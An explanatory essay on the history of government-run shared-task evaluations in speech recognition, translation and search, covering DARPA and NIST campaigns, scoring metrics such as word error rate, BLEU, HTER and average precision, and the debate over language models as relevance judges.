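# Government-run shared-task evaluations: their record in language technology and their use for testing frontier AI

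## What is a government-run shared-task evaluation, and why was it invented?

A shared task is a technical problem on which several teams' systems are scored using the same data, rules and metric (the formula that turns a system's output into a score). Many researchers call it a common task. Since the mid-1980s, governments have organised shared tasks in speech recognition, machine translation, text search and other parts of language technology. The United States has run most of them, through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which administers many of the tests. An evaluation round is one dated cycle, from the release of a plan and data to the scores and a workshop. A campaign is a series of rounds under one organiser.

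In speech recognition, for example, the organiser records people reading sentences aloud and transcribes exactly what they say. Each team receives the same recordings without the transcripts, runs its recogniser and sends back the output. The organiser compares this with the transcripts, counts the errors and reports every team's result. The teams then meet, and each has to explain what it built and how much each new idea helped. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) write in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that participants at these workshops also discuss the data and the scoring criteria, and change course before the next round if needed.

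With a published benchmark, by contrast, anyone can download the questions, often with the answers, and run the test themselves. The developer chooses when to run it, which settings to use and whether to report the score. A prize can reward a winner without requiring them to disclose their method. DARPA has offered prizes too, most famously in its Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles, but in its language programmes it paid research teams under contract and required them to disclose their methods. A regulator's safety test checks a product against a required standard, and failure can keep the product off the market. A shared task compares systems with one another and with the previous round instead of setting a pass mark of that kind, although a poor score could still hurt an American team when DARPA next awarded funding.

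### Training, development and test data

The organiser divides the data into three parts. Teams build their systems from the training data and check their progress on the development data, both of which come with correct answers. The test data stays hidden until the evaluation. Mark Liberman, who has taken part in the DARPA programmes since the 1980s, describes their order of events in *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018). The organisers first wrote a detailed plan in consultation with the researchers. NIST then published the scoring software, training data and development data at the start of the project, and withheld only the final test set.

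Publishing the scoring software let teams score themselves on the development data as often as they liked. Liberman recalls that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. But a team that adjusts its system hundreds of times against the same sentences ends up with a system that suits those sentences, partly by luck, and its score on them will overstate how well it handles new speech. Only blind test data, which participants have not seen before scoring, can reveal this overstatement, so the last portion of the data has to be withheld from them.

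A neutral party holds the test items because most others who could hold them have a stake in the result. A competitor could tune its system to the items, and a funding agency has its own reasons to hope for good results. In the DARPA speech programmes, the neutral party was NIST. In a stricter arrangement, called a sequestered test, the organiser never releases the data, so teams must bring their systems to the organiser for testing.

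Good data were also expensive. Cieri and colleagues recount that in the early 1990s even the largest companies could not easily afford enough, and small companies and universities risked dropping out of the research. DARPA therefore funded the creation of the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992. The consortium collects recordings and texts and distributes them to its members.

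### Pierce's attacks and the loss of funding

None of this existed when the US government first paid for language technology. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had supported machine translation for about a decade when they asked for outside advice in October 1963. In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), defined machine translation as producing useful output without any human editing, and found that nobody had achieved it for general scientific text. After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University had to bring in editors to repair the output, and translating this way took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more. The report also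 cited a reading test on translated Russian documents. In physics, people who read the raw machine output were 21 percent slower than those who read a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

The committee then printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM alongside recent output from four systems, and the ten-year-old sentences read better. In *ALPAC*, John Hutchins (1996), a historian of machine translation, calls this comparison a major flaw in the committee's method. The 1954 program could handle only a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems, two of them still prototypes, had to translate an article they had not been prepared for. Hutchins is right that this was unfair to the later systems. But the 1954 program's restrictions also mean that funders had learned almost nothing from the demonstration about how well a machine would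 translate ordinary text, and the committee itself called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

The cuts went further than ALPAC had recommended. The committee wanted $2.5 to $3 million a year for basic research on computers and language, and its first recommendation was work on practical methods for evaluating translations. Instead, Hutchins writes, substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for some twenty years, although a project at Wayne State University lasted until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975. ALPAC was not responsible for the whole decline, since the Georgetown project had received no money after 1963. Hutchins also doubts the well-known figure of $20 million for government spending on machine translation, and puts the real sum nearer $12 or $13 million.

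In 1969, Pierce criticized speech recognition research in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Pierce wrote that the typical researcher in the field builds an elaborate system that does very little or fails in some obscure way, and that nobody gains any sure knowledge from it: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." Pierce added that such people got their money through glamour and deceit, and that the glamour misled the researchers as much as the funders.

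In *Emerging trends* (2017), the computational linguist Kenneth Church blames these two texts for the funding winter that followed. The dates fit for translation but less well for speech, because DARPA started a large speech programme two years after the letter, against the advice of a committee led by Pierce.

### The speech programme of 1971–76

Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a machine that could understand any speaker using a vocabulary of 10,000 English words. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that his advisers cut the target to 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to continue for five more. At the end of the first five years, Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated two systems and Bolt, Beranek and Newman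 (BBN) demonstrated one. Two other contractors worked together on a fourth, which was never tested.

Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have met it, but this was disputed because DARPA and the researchers had not agreed on the details of the test at the outset. Some of DARPA's managers concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency dropped the planned second half. J.C.R. Licklider, one of the advisers, thought that the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced a device impressive enough to save it. Other observers thought that DARPA had imposed short-term targets on a field too young for them. Those critics would have had little sympathy for the next programme, which had even more tests.

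### How Charles Wayne restarted the money

DARPA resumed large-scale work on speech recognition in 1984. According to the National Research Council, its managers and the funded researchers agreed on the evaluation methods in advance, as a direct result of the quarrel over the earlier programme. Documents kept by the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) show discussions of test procedures still under way in June and July 1986 with Carnegie Mellon, BBN, Dragon Systems, MIT and Texas Instruments. The first trial came before a DARPA meeting in March 1987, for which BBN ran its recogniser on 100 sentences, 25 from each of four speakers. These sentences came from the development portion of the data, so even the first official scores did not meet the later ideal of a fully blind test.

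Church credits the restart to Charles Wayne, a government official who made funding conditional on evaluation, and argues that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. AI Magazine (2020) dates Wayne's first term as a DARPA programme manager from 1988 to 1992, after the first tests, though Wayne had a long career elsewhere in defence and intelligence. There is less doubt about the motive. In Liberman's account, the rules were a point-by-point response to Pierce. An objective metric, applied by a neutral agency to shared data, protected the funder against "glamour and deceit", and requiring participants to reveal their methods when the scores came out ensured that somebody learned something. In an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the AAAS (2011), Liberman described the method's origin as "an attempt to ensure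 against fraud".

Liberman's explanation stresses Pierce, and the National Research Council's stresses the argument over HARPY. The two explanations are compatible. Pierce had made it impossible to get funding for vague promises, and the argument over HARPY had shown that even a numerical target is not enough without an agreed test of whether it has been met. Neither explanation includes a prediction that testing would speed up research, and many people doubted that it would. Liberman remembers sceptics like Pierce who said, "You can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure", and researchers who felt they were back in first grade.

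### The main campaigns

The first tests used the Resource Management corpus, a collection of queries and commands read aloud. By 1991, when Wayne described the work in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, DARPA was also testing systems on spontaneous speech and on written messages. AT&T was taking part in the speech tests voluntarily, without DARPA funding. Later campaigns used the same design for other tasks and in other countries.

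| Began | Campaign | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | DARPA speech tests (US) | Transcribe sentences read aloud |
| 1987 | MUC, the Message Understanding Conferences (US) | Fill in database entries from Navy messages and, later, news reports |
| 1990 | ATIS, the Air Travel Information System (US) | Transcribe and answer spoken questions about flights |
| 1992 | TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference (US) | Find the relevant documents in a large collection |
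| 1999 | NTCIR (Japan) | Search texts in Japanese and other Asian languages |
| 2000 | CLEF (Europe) | Search across European languages |
| 2002 | EARS (US) | Transcribe news broadcasts and telephone conversations |
| 2004 | TC-STAR (European Union) | Translate speech, including speeches in the European Parliament |
| 2005 | GALE (US) | Transcribe and translate Arabic and Chinese, and extract information from them |
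| 2008 | Quaero (France) | Index and process multimedia and multilingual material |

Europe came late to large evaluation campaigns, although it had taken part in an early one. In 1981, a NATO research group compared speech recognisers on isolated digits. Joseph Mariani (2012), in *An Historical Perspective on Language Resources and Evaluation in Europe*, counts this as the first international, multilingual campaign of its kind. According to a timeline from the Saras Institute, the languages were English, Dutch, French and German, and the DARPA tests opened to foreign teams in 1992. European laboratories such as Cambridge University and LIMSI in France later competed in them.

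Cunningham, Gaizauskas and Wilks (1995) report in *A General Architecture for Text Engineering (GATE)* that the European Commission analysed what a counterpart to the American programmes would cost and rejected comparative evaluation. The three Sheffield researchers shared the worry about the expense of producing test data and running the contests. They also feared that laboratories would neglect new ideas if they all worked on one set of tasks.

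Europe then built up its own campaigns piecemeal. CLEF spent three years inside TREC before its organisers moved it to Europe, where they could more easily find people who knew the languages. France launched a programme in 2003 to evaluate language technology, mainly for French, in eight areas. Despite its earlier reluctance, the Commission funded TC-STAR, which held regular evaluation rounds in speech recognition and translation. Quaero was more ambitious. According to Carol Peters, the French government official who presented it at the 2007 CLEF workshop said it aimed to produce tools for both professional users and the general public.

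Governments now most want to measure frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single frontier model can handle many of these tasks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests these models for the US government, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests them for the British government.

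## How does one evaluation round work?

The plans, data and scores of the American speech tests of 1987 to 1994 survive, so we can follow a round from beginning to end. The best example is the round of November 1993, in which systems had to transcribe sentences read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. By then, NIST and the laboratories had spent six years correcting the mistakes of earlier rounds. The documents of this round refer to DARPA as ARPA, its name from 1993 to 1996.

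### Agreeing on the plan

The competitors helped to write the rules. A committee of twelve coordinated the data and the tests, and most of its members worked for laboratories that built speech recognisers, among them IBM, AT&T, BBN and Dragon Systems. George Doddington of SRI International, then its chairman, writes in *CSR Corpus Development* that the members could not agree on a single set of conditions for a trial run in February 1992. Some wanted no limits on training data, so that teams could improve their systems in any way they liked. Others wanted every team to train on the same data, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a system did better because of its method or because it had more recordings. The committee eventually recommended several alternatives.

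For 1993 it satisfied both sides with a design it called "hub and spoke". Every team had to enter a hub test, using standard training data and a standard language model (in these systems, a table of how likely each word is to follow the words before it). According to NIST's *November 1993 ARPA Continuous Speech Recognition Hub and Spoke Benchmark Tests* (1994), this was the only formal comparison possible across all the systems. A team could then submit another result on the same sentences, using any data and language model.

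The spokes were optional tests of particular problems, such as background noise, unfamiliar microphones and foreign accents. In most of them, a team ran its system with and without a new technique. For example, Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues report in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* that BBN's system had an error rate of 32.0 percent on non-native speakers without adaptation and 14.5 percent after adapting to 40 sentences from each speaker. BBN was the only entrant in that spoke, and no spoke drew more than three teams, so the spokes were more useful for judging techniques than for ranking laboratories.

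The plan also ruled out some easy ways to inflate a score. A team that ran several systems on one test had to name its main system before looking at any results, and had to report results for every system. Teams could not train on test data from earlier rounds, though they could occasionally check their systems against it. They could use private recordings only if they were willing to let the Linguistic Data Consortium publish them.

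### Collecting the data

Doddington explains that the committee chose read speech for most of the training data because the text being read already serves as the transcript, unless the reader slips. Spontaneous speech would have been more realistic, but someone has to transcribe it. The committee took the sentences from 50 million words of *Wall Street Journal* text. The committee wanted mostly spontaneous speech for testing, but the 1993 hub tests still used read speech.

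SRI made the recordings under contract to the consortium, and NIST put them on disc. The training and development data filled 31 CD-ROMs. Each hub test had only 200 sentences, 20 from each of ten speakers.

Choosing the test sentences caused trouble in the early rounds. In March 1987 the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST the following year, typically took the first 25 sentences on a speaker's tape. David Pallett, who organised the tests, regretted this in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, because people tend to read more carefully at the start of a session than towards the end. For the next round the Bureau reused 40 sentences on which BBN's system had made mistakes, hoping to show progress, but nobody completed the analysis.

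It was also hard to keep the test separate from the training data. BBN had written all the sentences for the first task, and both competitors, BBN and Carnegie Mellon, had the full list. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* acknowledges that some of the grammars had been fitted to that list, including the test sentences. In 1988 the researchers noticed that eight of the twelve test speakers also appeared in the data used to develop systems meant to work with any voice, so they drew up a standard training set of 72 other speakers.

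### Running the test

NIST released the 1993 test recordings in November. The teams ran their recognisers on their own computers, so NIST had to trust them not to listen to the recordings and adjust their systems. It still trusts participants like this in some evaluations. In the 2024 round on speaker recognition, where a system must decide whether a given person is present in a recording, participants had from 24 September to 1 November to process the test data. NIST (2024) forbade them to listen to it, watch it or transcribe it by hand.

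In 1987, the organisers tried a test that was harder to prepare for, in which three people visited BBN and Carnegie Mellon and read sentences to the systems in person. The systems were so slow that they recognised only three to five sentences in half an hour, and the visitors read in the rest for later processing. The visits took a great deal of effort, and the organisers dropped them in 1988.

Software bugs can spoil a submission too. In the flight-information tests of 1993, SRI discovered after the preliminary scoring that a bug had replaced some of its system's answers with "No Answer". ARPA's coordinating committee allowed SRI to submit again, and NIST printed the new results with the label "late, debugged".

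### Word error rate

To score a system's output, a program lines it up with the organiser's transcript, called the reference. It counts the words that the system substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides the total by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the speaker said "the cat sat on the mat" and the system produced "the cat sat in mat". The program counts "in" as a substitution for "on", and the missing "the" as a deletion. That makes two errors in six words, an error rate of 33 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent if a system adds many extra words.

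The program could also line up the two sentences by treating "on" as a deletion and "in" as an insertion, which would make three errors instead of two. To choose between alignments, it adds up penalty points for the errors in each and picks the one with the lowest total. Fisher and Fiscus explain in *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation* that NIST's software gave 4 points for a substitution and 3 for a deletion or an insertion, so that it would choose one substitution (4) over a deletion plus an insertion (6). The points are used only to choose the alignment, and every error counts equally in the score.

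The search for the lowest-penalty alignment understates the error rates of bad systems, because it finds accidental matches and pairs up unrelated words. Melvyn Hunt, a speech researcher in Ottawa, measured this bias by simulation, and Pallett reports his figures. For a system that got 96 percent of the words right, the bias was tiny. For one that got only 19 percent right, Hunt's figures imply a true error rate of about 181 percent, which the software would have reported as about 154 percent. Fisher and Fiscus later tried aligning words by their sounds. Thirteen speech scientists compared the two methods on 25 sentences without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one in 292 of 325 judgements.

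In the first round, the laboratories used different scoring programs. They also disagreed on what counted as a word. BBN's system, for example, wrote "San Diego" as two words, while the reference had it as one. The Bureau then combined the best features of several laboratories' programs and distributed the result to everyone. According to OpenSLR, NIST's scoring software is in the public domain because government employees wrote it.

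A more basic weakness of word error rate is that it counts all words equally. Dropping "not" counts as one error, the same as dropping "the", even though it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Pallett's 1988 paper mentions that good systems often made a large share of their errors by dropping "the", usually without harming the meaning.

The flight-information tests came closer to measuring usefulness, since they also checked whether the system gave the right answer. Until 1993, a wrong answer was penalised twice as heavily as no answer. ARPA's programme manager then decided to penalise the two equally, and Pallett and colleagues observe that most systems almost stopped declining to answer. The developers had followed the metric, even though a wrong flight time can be much worse for a traveller than none.

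### Disputes over the answer key

Transcribers make mistakes, and teams have an incentive to look for them. In 1993 NIST introduced an official period for complaints in the *Wall Street Journal* tests. Six laboratories submitted 22 reports questioning the transcripts of 151 different sentences, and NIST changed 83 of those transcripts. Most of the changes concerned words with more than one acceptable spelling, such as compounds, and NIST often accepted both versions.

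The flight-information tests, which used spontaneous speech, drew about 140 complaints. In one recording, an open microphone had picked up the experimenter talking quietly in the background. The transcribers had marked this stretch as unintelligible, and several teams objected because every word their systems found there counted as an insertion error. NIST had it fully transcribed, but most systems did just as badly, now with deletions and substitutions as well as insertions. The recording added about 0.3 percentage points to most teams' error rates, and Pallett and colleagues concede that it should never have been in the test.

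### Is the difference real?

On the larger hub test, error rates under the standard conditions ranged from 11.7 percent, for the French laboratory LIMSI, to 19.0 percent. With only 200 sentences, a team could easily gain a small lead by luck.

Gillick and Cox (1989), in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, proposed two ways to check. McNemar's test looks only at the items that one system got right and the other got wrong. If the systems are equally good, each should win about half of these. But the test assumes that errors are independent, and in continuous speech one misheard word often leads to another. For continuous speech they recommended a matched-pairs test. In NIST's version, a program cuts the test into segments, separated by stretches that both systems got right, and takes the difference in the number of errors in each segment. If d is the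 average difference, s the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of segments, then:

Z = d / (s / √n)

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time if the systems were equally good.

NIST applied both tests, along with two others that compare the systems speaker by speaker. The simpler of these two is the sign test. With ten speakers, one system has to do better on at least nine for the result to be significant at the 5 percent level. Neither LIMSI's lead over Cambridge University nor Cambridge's lead over Carnegie Mellon was significant.

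Pallett and colleagues also found that three of the ten speakers gave every system trouble. These three spoke at 165 to 175 words a minute, while the others spoke at about 115 to 145. Ten different speakers might have produced noticeably different error rates, and perhaps a different ranking of the systems. NIST's staff thought larger test sets would have been more informative. A new test set also brings new speakers, so some of the change in scores between years may be due to them.

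### The workshop and the rules on advertising

The teams met in Princeton from 6 to 8 March 1994 to explain their systems. Each had run its system under the standard conditions, so they could separate the effect of better methods from that of more data. BBN, for instance, had made 13.9 percent fewer errors when it could choose its own training data and language model.

NIST has since made explaining a system a condition of taking part. In 2024 a team received its scores only after NIST accepted a full description of its system, including the data it used and the computing time it needed. NIST encouraged teams to estimate how much each major component contributed. Every team also had to send someone to present its system at the workshop in Puerto Rico that December, or face exclusion from future rounds.

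A few months after the 1993 round, NIST released the test recordings, transcripts and scoring software to the public so that laboratories that had not taken part could run the same test. After the release, the test could never be blind again, so the next round needed new data.

Under the 2024 rules, participants may publish their own results but may not publicly compare themselves with other named teams unless those teams agree in writing. They may not advertise their rank, even if they came first, or claim that NIST endorses their product. NIST's summary report leaves out participants' names, but in 1993 NIST printed a table of scores that named every laboratory. For a later speaker recognition challenge, it let participants republish the leaderboard unaltered.

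The ban on advertising comes from a federal regulation that forbids anyone to use NIST's test results to suggest that the agency recommends a product. The ban also makes practical sense because developers run the tests themselves, as NIST pointed out in a notice attached to the 1993 results, so NIST cannot vouch for a product as an independent inspector might. Without the ban, companies would also advertise differences that are not statistically significant as victories. Companies would have less reason to enter voluntarily, or to explain their methods in front of competitors, if they expected those competitors to advertise their defeat. However, the ban also means that the public learns less about which system is best.

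### Scoring translations with BLEU and HTER

A recording usually has one correct transcript, but a sentence has many correct translations. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed a way around this in 2002 with BLEU, a metric that NIST soon adopted for its translation tests. It measures how many of the words and short phrases in the system's output also occur in one or more human translations. If p1 is the share of single words that match, p2 the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four words, then:

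BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for output that is too short. Without it, a system could score well by translating only the easy words. BP equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output.

In the same example, four of the five words in "the cat sat in mat" match the reference, as do two of the four pairs and one of the three triples. Neither of the two four-word sequences matches, so the product is zero. Researchers therefore normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where some longer sequences will match.

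BLEU costs almost nothing to run, so a team can use it every day. But it measures similarity of wording, so a good translation that uses different words from the references will score badly. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) describes an example from NIST's 2005 test of translation from Arabic. Human judges ranked one entry first, while BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had helped edit that entry, and their improvements did not match the reference translations.

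DARPA's GALE programme used a more expensive metric, the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER. An editor compares the system's output with a reference translation and changes as little as possible until the output is fluent and has the right meaning. A program then counts the edits:

HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / words in the reference

A shift moves a word or phrase to another place and counts as one edit, however long the phrase is. Suppose a system produces "on the mat sat the cat". Compared word by word with "the cat sat on the mat", this has at least four errors, a word error rate of 67 percent. A human editor would probably leave it unchanged, which would give an HTER of zero.

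Skilled editors need several minutes per sentence, so teams cannot use HTER for daily development. Editors also differ in how much they change, so some of the difference between two scores may come from the editors. Like word error rate, HTER gives a missing "not" the same weight as a missing "the".

### Scoring search engines by pooling

The difficulty in evaluating search is the number of documents to judge. The best-known early test collection, built at Cranfield in England in the 1960s, had 1,400 abstracts and 200 queries. In 1991 DARPA asked NIST for a collection of about a million documents, as Soboroff recounts in *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*. Judging every document against each of 50 queries would take 50 million decisions. At 30 seconds each, that is about 200 years of full-time work.

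TREC, the search campaign that NIST started in response, uses the competitors' systems to choose which documents people read. Voorhees describes the procedure in *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology*. NIST's assessors write the queries, and each team returns a ranked list of its system's top 1,000 documents for each query. NIST pools the documents near the top of each list, often the first 100, and removes duplicates. The assessors then judge whether each document in the pool is relevant. They don't read documents outside the pool, and the scoring program treats those as irrelevant.

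TREC's usual metric is average precision. For each relevant document in the list, the program calculates what share of the documents down to that point are relevant. It adds up these shares and divides by R, the number of documents known to be relevant:

AP = (sum of the precision at each relevant document) / R

This can be unfair to a system that did not contribute to the pool. For example, a query might have three relevant documents, of which the assessors have seen only two. If a new search engine ranks all three at the top, starting with the unjudged one, it should get a perfect score of 1. But the program treats the first document as irrelevant, calculates a precision of 1/2 at the second and 2/3 at the third, and divides the sum by two, which gives 0.58.

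Justin Zobel measured this bias in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998). Zobel removed the relevant documents that only one participating system had found, then scored that system again as if it had never taken part. The scores usually changed little, so comparisons between systems were still reliable, even though the pools had probably missed 30 to 50 percent of the relevant documents.

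In 2007 Chris Buckley, with Soboroff, Voorhees and another colleague at NIST, reported less reassuring results from a collection of about a million news articles. The collection was so large that articles containing the words of the query filled the top of most systems' lists, and therefore most of the pool. One system that searched differently found many relevant documents that no other system had found. If its results had been left out of the pool, its score would have fallen sharply.

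The danger is greatest for an unusual new method, which is what a research programme hopes to find. Including many different systems in the pool helps. Voorhees argues that a single organisation could not build a test collection of the same quality, because its methods would bias the selection.

### Language models as relevance judges

A language model can read far more documents than a team of assessors, so it could in principle judge those that the pool leaves out. TREC was already trying this out when 44 researchers met in Washington in July 2024 to discuss the future of the field. *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* (Allan, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which came out of that meeting, lists the limits of automatic judging among the topics to study.

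Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues compared human and automatic judgements from TREC's 2024 track on retrieval for AI-generated answers. The model that made the automatic judgements was more lenient than the human assessors, but both ranked the competing systems in much the same order. The team concluded that automatic judgements could replace human ones for measuring a system's overall performance. Human assessors also disagree about many documents. Earlier research at NIST had found that these disagreements hardly affect the ranking of systems, which suggests that a model's judgements can be useful even if some are wrong.

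Soboroff, who took part in that comparison, nevertheless argues against the practice in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). A model that can tell which documents are relevant is itself a search system. If its judgements become the answer key, no competitor can score higher than the model, and a system loses points for finding a relevant document that the model marked as irrelevant.

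Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz raised a further objection the same year in *LLM-Based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. A team can use the judging model, or a similar one, to sort its own results before submitting them. They point to an entry built this way that ranked far higher under automatic judgements than under human ones. They also argue that agreement across all systems hides disagreement about the best few, which are the ones researchers most want to compare.

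Despite these objections, automatic judges can still be useful during development. A developer comparing today's version with yesterday's can tolerate some errors, and a model costs much less than a panel of assessors. In an official round, though, teams have a strong incentive to exploit the judge's mistakes, and more and more of them build their search systems on the same models that would judge them. Human assessors should therefore still decide the official scores, at least for the leading systems.

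## Did measured performance improve?

Speech recognisers improved greatly over thirty years of testing. Search engines improved quickly for a few years and then stalled, and performance on the hardest information extraction task barely improved. These trends are hard to quantify because the organisers kept changing the tests.

### Comparing scores from different years

The test data changed from round to round, and the sponsors made the tasks harder on purpose. When systems did well on sentences read aloud, DARPA's managers moved on to news broadcasts and telephone calls. A system could therefore improve and still score worse than it had the year before.

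At TREC in 1992, the search questions were long descriptions that came with a list of useful keywords. NIST dropped the keywords in 1994 and cut each question to a single sentence in 1995. *Summary Performance Comparisons TREC-2 Through TREC-8* (Sparck Jones, 1999) gives the average question length as 107 words at the first TREC, 16 at the fourth and 52 at the eighth. Chris Buckley and colleagues at Cornell University got an average precision of 0.342 with their 1994 system on the 1994 questions. When they ran that system on the 1995 questions, it scored 0.201, while their 1995 system scored 0.294. The new system was therefore 46 percent better on the same questions, although Cornell's score fell 14 percent from one year to the next.

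Few laboratories can make this comparison, because they would have to keep years-old software running. It is easier to run a new system on an old test, and most long series of scores were produced this way. But the answers to an old test are usually public, and researchers may have tuned their systems to them. An organiser can avoid both problems by keeping one test set secret and reusing it every year, but then the teams cannot study their errors on it.

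### Speech recognition

DARPA's first tests used a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, and the easier version used a grammar that limited which words could follow one another. By the early 1990s, the best systems made errors on fewer than 4 percent of words in that version, even with speakers who were not in their training data. On spontaneous questions about air travel, the best error rate was below 3 percent by the mid-1990s.

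Newspaper sentences were harder because the vocabulary was much larger. In November 1993, the best system under standard conditions had an error rate of 11.7 percent. A year later, Cambridge University's system reached 7.2 percent on sentences from several business publications. But teams in the later test could choose their own training data and language model, so only part of the difference reflects progress in methods.

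These scores were still far from human performance. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) collected the best published results for people and machines on six sets of recordings. The best machine got 0.72 percent of spoken digit strings wrong, while human listeners got 0.009 percent wrong. On newspaper sentences read aloud, careful human transcribers made errors on fewer than 0.4 percent of the words. The gap was even wider in noise and in spontaneous speech.

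Lippmann also points out that these comparisons make the machines look better than they were. He took the best recogniser for each set of recordings, and no single recogniser could have matched all of those scores. Developers tuned their systems to one task by restricting the vocabulary, adjusting the grammar and training under the conditions of the test, and the same system usually did worse on other tasks. A falling error rate on one test can therefore overstate how much recognisers have improved at handling speech in general. Some of the human scores were also inflated, because several experimenters let people listen repeatedly or took a majority vote among listeners, which could halve the errors.

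News broadcasts added music, background noise and unscripted talk to the tests. In a 1995 pilot on *Marketplace*, a public radio business programme, the lowest error rate was 27 percent. IBM had the lowest rate in 1998, 13.5 percent on a wider selection of radio and television news, but its lead over LIMSI and Cambridge was not statistically significant. The lowest error rate had halved in three years, but the programmes were different and the systems had far more training data.

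Error rates also don't reflect how much computing a system needs. The best system in 1998 took about 2,000 times the length of the recording, so a single computer would have needed 250 days to transcribe the three hours of test material. NIST ran a separate test for systems that took no more than ten times the length of the recording. The best of these had an error rate of 16.1 percent. It made 19 percent more errors than the best system overall but used about 1/200 of the computing time. For anyone who wanted to use a recogniser, this was probably a bigger advance than lowering the record error rate by another percentage point.

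Some uses of speech recognition did not need a low error rate. NIST also tested how well search engines could find news stories in about 100 hours of broadcasts. A system from the University of Massachusetts had an average precision of 0.567 when it searched perfect transcripts, and 0.508 when it searched the output of a speech recogniser. Search results got only slightly worse as recognition errors increased, across a wide range of error rates.

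### Telephone conversations and the EARS target

Telephone conversations are hard for speech recognisers because people interrupt each other, restart sentences and swallow words. In the mid-1990s the best recognisers still got more than 40 percent of the words wrong in Switchboard, a collection of calls between strangers. By 2002, when DARPA started its EARS programme, the error rate on conversations was 25 to 30 percent, according to the speech researcher Nelson Morgan in Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. EARS aimed to cut this by a factor of five in five years, to about 5 or 6 percent, a goal Morgan called "extremely ambitious".

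NIST kept one test set hidden and reused it each year to measure progress. On this set, a joint system from BBN and LIMSI made about half as many errors in 2004 as in 2002, on both telephone calls and broadcasts. That was fast progress, though well short of a fivefold cut, and it is some of the best evidence from any of these campaigns because the test stayed fixed and secret. DARPA replaced EARS with GALE in 2005, so nobody found out how far EARS would have got in its remaining two years.

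Companies reached the target about a decade later. In October 2016 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9 percent on the Switchboard calls in a test that NIST had first used in 2000, and said this matched the professional transcribers it had hired. IBM reported 5.5 percent in March 2017, and Microsoft 5.1 percent that August. The best system in 2000 had an error rate of about 19 percent on the same calls, so the rate fell almost fourfold in 17 years. DARPA had wanted a fivefold cut within five years.

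There are reasons to discount the companies' results a little. The test had been public for years, and most of its Switchboard speakers also appeared in the training data, a flaw researchers had also noticed in DARPA's tests in 1988. IBM also found that human transcribers got 5.1 percent of the words wrong, a lower error rate than Microsoft had estimated. On the other half of the test, calls between friends and relatives, IBM's system got 10.3 percent wrong, compared with 6.8 percent for its human transcribers. Still, all this could explain at most a small part of the fall from 19 percent.

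Systems now transcribe clear speech with few errors. In the summer of 2025, the best models on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face got fewer than 2 percent of words wrong in clearly read audiobooks and about 10 percent wrong in recordings of meetings. Anyone can download these tests, so the figures are less reliable than those from NIST's hidden test in EARS, but the gap between read speech and conversation has existed since the campaigns began.

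### Translation

DARPA set its translation targets as percentages of accuracy, defined as one minus HTER, an error rate based on human editing. Joseph Olive's presentation *Language Research at DARPA*, from around 2006, put the accuracy of systems at the time at 55 percent for Arabic and Chinese text and 35 percent for speech. The GALE programme was supposed to raise these figures to 75 and 65 percent within a year, and translation was to reach 95 percent in five years. For text, the five-year target meant cutting the error rate ninefold, from 45 percent to 5 percent.

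Olive shows how an editor would score one sentence from a news report on Iraq. In the reference translation, the military wing of the al-Qaeda Jihad Organization in Mesopotamia had assassinated one of the "criminal tyrants" in the city of Baquba. The system wrongly translated the organisation's name as ordinary words and called Baquba "the city of penalty". The editor needed 11 changes in 33 words, which makes the translation 67 percent accurate. A reader would learn that someone had been assassinated, but not where or by which group. So even the first year's target of 75 percent would have allowed translations with serious mistakes.

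Such translations were nevertheless useful for deciding what to read. By May 2005, when translation software was still far from 95 percent accurate, a team at US Central Command was using it to process 5,000 Arabic documents a week and sending only 300 of them, or 6 percent, to human translators.

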